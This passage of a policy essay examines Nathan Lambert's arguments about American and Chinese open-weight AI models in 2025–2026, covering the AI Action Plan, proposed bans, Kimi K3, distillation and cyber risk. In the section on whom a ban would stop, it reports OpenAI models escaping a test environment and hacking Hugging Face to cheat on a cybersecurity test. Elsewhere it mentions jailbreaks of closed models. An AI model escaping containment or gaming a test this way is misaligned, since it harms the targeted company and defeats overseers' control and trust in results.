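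Lambert named immigration as the plan's biggest omission. Too many researchers could not get American visas in time for the leading AI conferences, he wrote, so those conferences could no longer take place only in the US. This is a fair complaint about a plan to lead the world in AI research. The omission also affects his own project, because he thought China's larger number of AI researchers was one of its advantages in open models.

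Lambert also thought it would be hard to admit in a document like the Plan that Chinese models were outcompeting American ones. The Plan comes close to admitting this when it says that the US needs "to ensure America has leading open models", which suggests that the US did not clearly have them already.

Where the Plan discusses Chinese models, it calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to test them for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Lambert inferred that immediate executive action to ban Qwen or DeepSeek was unlikely. The inference was reasonable for the short term, since officials who are still planning to study a model are probably not about to ban it. It is a much weaker guide to later policy, because CAISI's findings could become the evidence for a ban. Lambert limited his prediction to the time being, and the argument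 over restrictions returned in 2026.

### Customers at home and abroad

FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) pointed out that the Plan does not encourage federal agencies to use open models themselves, although the AI Alliance had asked for this. Lambert did not discuss the omission. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, had earlier told FedScoop that government purchasing could give open-source technology the market it lacked. Whitney McNamara of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies disagreed that the Plan should be so prescriptive, arguing that proprietary software is often the right choice.

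Surman's idea addresses Lambert's point about business value, but it would only partly solve the problem. An agency can download an open model for free and pay a contractor to run it, so the developer may receive none of the money. Purchasing rules would have to favour companies that train open models, or the government would have to pay for the training directly.

The London think tank Chatham House argued in *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) that the Plan treats the rest of the world as a market that either the US or China will supply. The Plan calls for "full-stack" exports, meaning hardware, models, software and standards sold together, and Chatham House expected this to leave allies dependent on American companies. It was surprised by the Plan's support for open models and saw an opportunity in it, since countries like the UK could build their own products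 on these models.

Open weights fit awkwardly with a strategy of making other countries dependent on the United States. A foreign government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever happens to its relations with Washington, although it may still need American chips. Dean Ball, who worked on the Plan at OSTP, told Lambert in early 2026 that people in other countries were afraid that an American president would switch off closed models their public services relied on. Open American models would be more attractive to those countries than the export packages, but probably less profitable for the companies selling them.

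### What had happened by late 2026

The best audit of the Plan is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers 103 recommendations up to 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly implemented 54, and was still working on nine. The other 33 could not be verified from public information.

Of the Plan's measures on open models, the NAIRR fared best. Its pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF instead set up a permanent operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the centre on 1 September. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with help from its counterpart in Texas. NSF reports that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, with over 25 private partners. The centre is what the Plan asked for, but its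 funding is small. A funding notice posted by Boston University offered up to $35 million for up to five years, or about $7 million a year, to run it. That pays for coordination and support, but would cover little of the cost of a 10,000-GPU cluster.

The government had not created a spot or forward market for computing power. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements on new ways to finance AI infrastructure, but these treat computing power as something to invest in. The agreements may increase supply without making it easier for a university to rent a cluster for a month.

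OSTP does not seem to have published the new research strategy either. NITRD, which collected 333 responses about it, still describes it in the future tense, and the White House's list of OSTP announcements between May and early October 2026 does not include it. The Wilson Center does not mention NTIA's work with smaller businesses, and there is no clear public sign that this work took place.

Open models also became less prominent in the administration's statements on AI. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), the OSTP director's January testimony to Congress on the administration's progress, does not mention them. In August the White House published a national security technology strategy that lists 12 subfields of AI. *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that open weights were not among them. The strategy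 says its lists are not comprehensive, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

On 14 August 2025, three weeks after the Plan, NSF announced $75 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for science, with another $77 million from Nvidia. The NSF grant was the most substantial federal support for open models, though it was not one of the five actions. The project was very close to Ai2's first recommendation. Michael Kratsios said that it "puts the Action Plan to work".

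But the Plan probably did not cause the award. NSF could hardly have reviewed a $75 million proposal in three weeks. The award number in NSF's *Research Infrastructure* record also begins with 24, which under the agency's usual numbering means Ai2 applied in the 2024 fiscal year, under Biden. The Trump administration deserves credit for approving the money while cutting other research, but not for the idea.

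The award was also smaller than Lambert's project required. It runs until July 2030, so the combined $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, and some of that supports teams at four universities. Lambert's estimate for American DeepSeek works out to $50 million to $250 million a year. Renting the 10,000 GPUs that ATOM recommended would cost about $175 million a year, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each GPU.

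Lambert was still looking for the rest when he spoke to Ball for *Dean Ball on open models and government control* on Interconnects. He said that his own work was "totally falling behind the frontier", and he did not know whether the government could create an open alternative to systems like Claude. He would not advocate a Manhattan Project to build one. He thought a consortium of large companies might eventually pay for one, but if he wanted to build another Ai2 in the near term, he would do it mostly by "befriending a billionaire".

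## Lambert's response to proposals to restrict open models in 2026

While Lambert was looking for funding for American open models, parts of the government were looking for ways to limit Chinese ones. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, describes how the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have required Americans to get a licence to export to them. Lambert quotes more of the same reporting in *Kimi K3*, an Interconnects essay from July 2026. Commerce had circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025, and the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Lambert correctly inferred from the Action Plan, which praised open models,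 that no ban was imminent, but officials were drafting restrictions in the same summer that the Plan came out.

### From a voluntary review to talk of a ban

Pressure to restrict open models grew in 2026 because AI got much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong cybersecurity skills, and let only a few partners use it. In June, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the government can access certain models in the 30 days before they come out, according to Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

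National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that the order "also includes open-source scanning and deconfliction" (Semafor, *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models*, 2026). The phrase could just mean checking open-source software for security flaws, and Cairncross presented the work as a way to strengthen American open source. But an unnamed senior official mentioned "plenty of ongoing work" beyond the order, which left room for action on Chinese open models.

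The government soon went further than a voluntary review. On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Claude Fable, another closed Anthropic model, and the White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models completely because the rule was so hard to comply with, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Lambert thought the threat to open models was now more serious than in earlier scares, because the government had acted against closed models of similar ability. By mid-June an interagency panel had also approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

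On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release its weights on 27 July. It came second on one independent index and third on another, behind Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert said it was clearly the strongest open model ever released. He thought it had cut the lead of the best American closed models to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

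Within about a week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, or training its own models on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings now seemed certain. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

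The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), hosted by Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. The letter concedes that open weights carry real risks, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. Lambert's Interconnects AI signed, as did Arcee AI, which he advises. Ai2 is not on Microsoft's list. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI signed late, days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as warning policymakers about powerful open models.

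### The forecast

Lambert had published his forecast, *6 months to live for open models* (2026), on 12 July, four days before Moonshot announced K3. He wrote that the most likely action was "to ban or indefinitely delay any open-weights model meaningfully above" the level of GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. He expected this within six months, or by 12 January 2027. He reasoned that an open model would soon match Mythos, the government's new tests would flag it, and frightened officials would intervene.

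By early December this had not happened. K3 was already above the level he named, and Washington neither banned nor delayed it. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that on 4 August White House officials presented a testing framework that exempted American open-weight models. They asked for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The exemption is odd on security grounds, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released. It was tolerable in August because American open models were well behind the frontier. Xinhua also reported that the government might review exempt models later if their capabilities jump.

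Congress has been more interested in what the government itself buys. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that had not become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern", or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others, or models substantially derived from theirs, including by fine-tuning or distillation. An American startup that fine-tunes Qwen could therefore lose military customers even if it runs the model on its own computers. In his July essay, Lambert also made a milder prediction, that an executive order would probably affect only Chinese models and government use. Both proposals have those limits, although they come from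 Congress.

The most consequential action so far is a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November and uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, from November to the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule does not fulfil Lambert's forecast, because it does not stop anyone from publishing or downloading a finished model, but it could easily do more than the procurement bills to limit Americans' choice of open models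 in 2027.

### Whom a ban would stop

Lambert's most persuasive argument is that an American ban would not stop bad actors. He wrote that attackers can very easily get a model as long as it is legal in China. A ban would mostly restrict law-abiding American companies, including those trying to defend themselves.

The case of Hugging Face in July supports his argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked the company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, the models' safeguards interfered because the work involved sending them real attack commands. Uren says the company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, rather than the usual days. Companies with closed models could fix some of this by giving vetted defenders fuller access, as OpenAI and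 Anthropic do through special programmes, but a victim would still have to send them sensitive data.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that a ban would be useless for this purpose. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, he said the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". This contradicts Lambert, who had written two weeks earlier that Anthropic was "effectively" asking for a ban on nearly all Chinese open-weights models. However, the sanctions Bessent had threatened against Chinese companies for distillation might have a similar effect to a ban on American users.

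Amodei still thinks open models may be more dangerous than closed ones because developers have little control over how people use them and cannot withdraw them, the same reasons NTIA gave in 2024. He wants strict controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Mandatory tests might come close to a ban in practice. A closed model that could help make a weapon might pass because its developer can block dangerous requests, but an open model with the same ability could not rely on that defence. If failing the test prevented release, open models could be stuck below a certain level of capability, roughly as Lambert predicted. Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails. He points to research on training methods that might make open models safer, and says that tests should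 determine how risky open models are.

Lambert and Amodei both think that limits on open models would have to be global. Lambert wrote that only an international agreement could cap the models' progress, and that the world was not close to one. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible, because AI-assisted biological weapons would threaten China too. Lambert reported that Xi Jinping had publicly committed China to open-source AI in the week K3 came out, but Uren cited reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on open models.

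### Closed models leak too

Lambert also objects to the idea that only open models are insecure. Users on Discord got unauthorised access to Mythos while it was in its most limited private test, and people keep finding jailbreaks for other closed models. He argues that a company with a truly dangerous model should not offer it through an API at all.

This is a good criticism of closed companies, but it does not answer Amodei's point about withdrawal. When Amazon reported the jailbreak in Fable, Anthropic could at least take the model offline. After Lambert suggested that the biggest short-term risk could be AI laboratories' failure to secure their own systems, a reader made the related objection on Interconnects that nobody would have to secure anything before running an equally capable open model.

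Lambert also argued that the cost of running such a model would limit who could use it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written the week Anthropic announced the model, he guessed that running something like Mythos might take about 100 Nvidia H100 processors, at roughly $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open version "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", though he acknowledged that many groups could still afford it.

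They certainly could. US prosecutors link Scattered Spider, a loose network of hackers known for recruiting teenagers, to more than $100 million in ransom payments. At Lambert's price, that would pay for:

$100,000,000 ÷ $10,000 a day = 10,000 days, or about 27 years

The model is too expensive for bored individuals to run, but a criminal group with a record of successful extortion could afford it. Running costs also tend to fall as chips and models improve.

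Officials were mostly worried about how little time they had. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI hacking abilities from attackers. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote in the summer that open models did not yet match Mythos at hacking. But experts told Axios in *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that within months open models would be able to repeat what OpenAI's models had done.

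Lambert proposes using those months to prepare. In April he called a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing", because it gives people time to get ready while still letting open models thrive. After K3 he proposed a crash programme to build government and independent capacity to test models, which would also help with NTIA's earlier idea of measuring the gap. But three to five months is a short time to patch the world's software. The new chip rule may lengthen the delay, and his arguments against a ban do not work against it, because data centres, unlike open models, cannot be downloaded. His better counterargument is that Chinese laboratories can make up for some of the missing chips by training more efficiently. Moonshot says it improved K3's training efficiency by about 2.5 times over its predecessor, Kimi K2.

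His arguments are least convincing on biology, which these essays barely discuss. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can patch a flaw in days, but giving everyone the same model does not help much if the defenders also need to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

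### The distillation dispute

Amodei says distillation takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so Chinese companies can build much better models than their chips would ordinarily allow and get within a few months of the American frontier. He is more concerned about the Chinese state's backing for this than about whether the resulting models are open.

Lambert calls the campaign regulatory capture. He wrote that Anthropic had shared little technical evidence and would gain a lot commercially if the government banned the competitors it accused. David Sacks, who advises the administration on AI, raised the same concern about scrutiny of open models. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to ask for more evidence, but it does not make the accusation false. Forlini points out that the other side has interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and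 many startups want cheaper models. Lambert's own jobs also give him an interest in the outcome.

He also argued that if Anthropic's technology is as powerful as it says, the company should be able to secure its API, so one of the two claims must be wrong. This doesn't follow, because someone distilling a model sends it questions and saves the answers, much as a paying customer does. It is hard to tell them apart without shutting out real customers, and a model can be very good at hacking without making that easy.

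Still, events have favoured Lambert's policy of letting companies protect themselves. In October, Anthropic described new defences that detect bulk copying, reduce the quotas of suspicious accounts and stop users from editing conversation history to extract the model's reasoning. According to Zhou, the company claims these defences cut the amount of reasoning text people could extract by 90 to 99%. Sacks suggested that such defences could make government action less necessary. Anthropic warned that copying would move to less protected services unless other companies did the same. This is a problem for Lambert's approach, but the industry could probably solve it without any bans.

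Lambert thought distillation had contributed to Moonshot's K3 only to a relatively small degree, if at all, and Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, also doubted that it could explain the model's performance. Lambert's claim is weaker now that one of the Business Times' sources has attributed the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly to better safeguards against distillation. This account rests on a single anonymous source, and Z.ai may depend on distillation more than Moonshot does. But if the source is right, distillation matters quite a lot to at least one leading Chinese laboratory.

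### The American alternative

Lambert expected a strong open model from an American company to ease the pressure for restrictions, because people would stop seeing open models as a Chinese project built on copying. He urged Microsoft and Meta to release one as soon as possible. As with ATOM, he treated China's lead in open models as a reason to build more of them in the United States.

He had made a broader version of this case on 19 June in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed with Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected. They published it themselves after several media outlets turned it down. They renewed his 2024 warning that restrictions would help China, this time with the sensible argument that restrictions would push other countries towards Chinese models. Their claim that transparency makes open models safer is weaker because it relies on an analogy with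 open-source software, where programmers can find bugs by reading the code. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, and most of the models in question are not fully open.

American companies did start to release more open models. In early October, the US startup Reflection AI published its first open-weight model, Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. Later that month, Lambert responded to a release from Meta by writing on Interconnects, "US open weights are back!" These releases did not prevent the November chip rule, and they cannot have caused the exemption for American open models, which came earlier. Washington's measures mostly single out Chinese companies. Good American substitutes would help protect the principle of openness, but probably not Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi. They could even make Chinese models easier to restrict, since American businesses would have less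 to lose.

### Waiting for the first disaster

The blogger Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from August. He predicts that open weights probably will not last, but sees no point in fighting them now. He values the freedom of owning an AI, and thinks that people who worry about AI risk should save their political influence for dangers that come without warning. He argues that open models will come with a warning, because criminals will use them to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments will then panic and ban them.

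He applies the same argument to bioterrorism. Most attempts fail, and the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come first and prompt a ban. He admits that attempts are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a large attack might happen without a small one before it.

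Lambert's objection also applies to Alexander's plan. A ban after the first disaster would leave the model that caused it on thousands of computers, and could hold back stronger models only if China joined in. Waiting may be tolerable for hacking, where companies can recover and patch their systems, but it is much riskier with a pandemic.

In July, Lambert thought that even publishing the weights of Mythos would do relatively minor harm. He was less sure by 30 October, when he published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He wrote that AI's cyber risks had "started to materialize" that month with a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures. He took some comfort from reports that emergency responders were overstretched, because it meant people were working hard to patch the internet. In April, he had already accepted that cyberattacks might be the "red line" beyond which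 releasing more capable weights becomes "morally grey".
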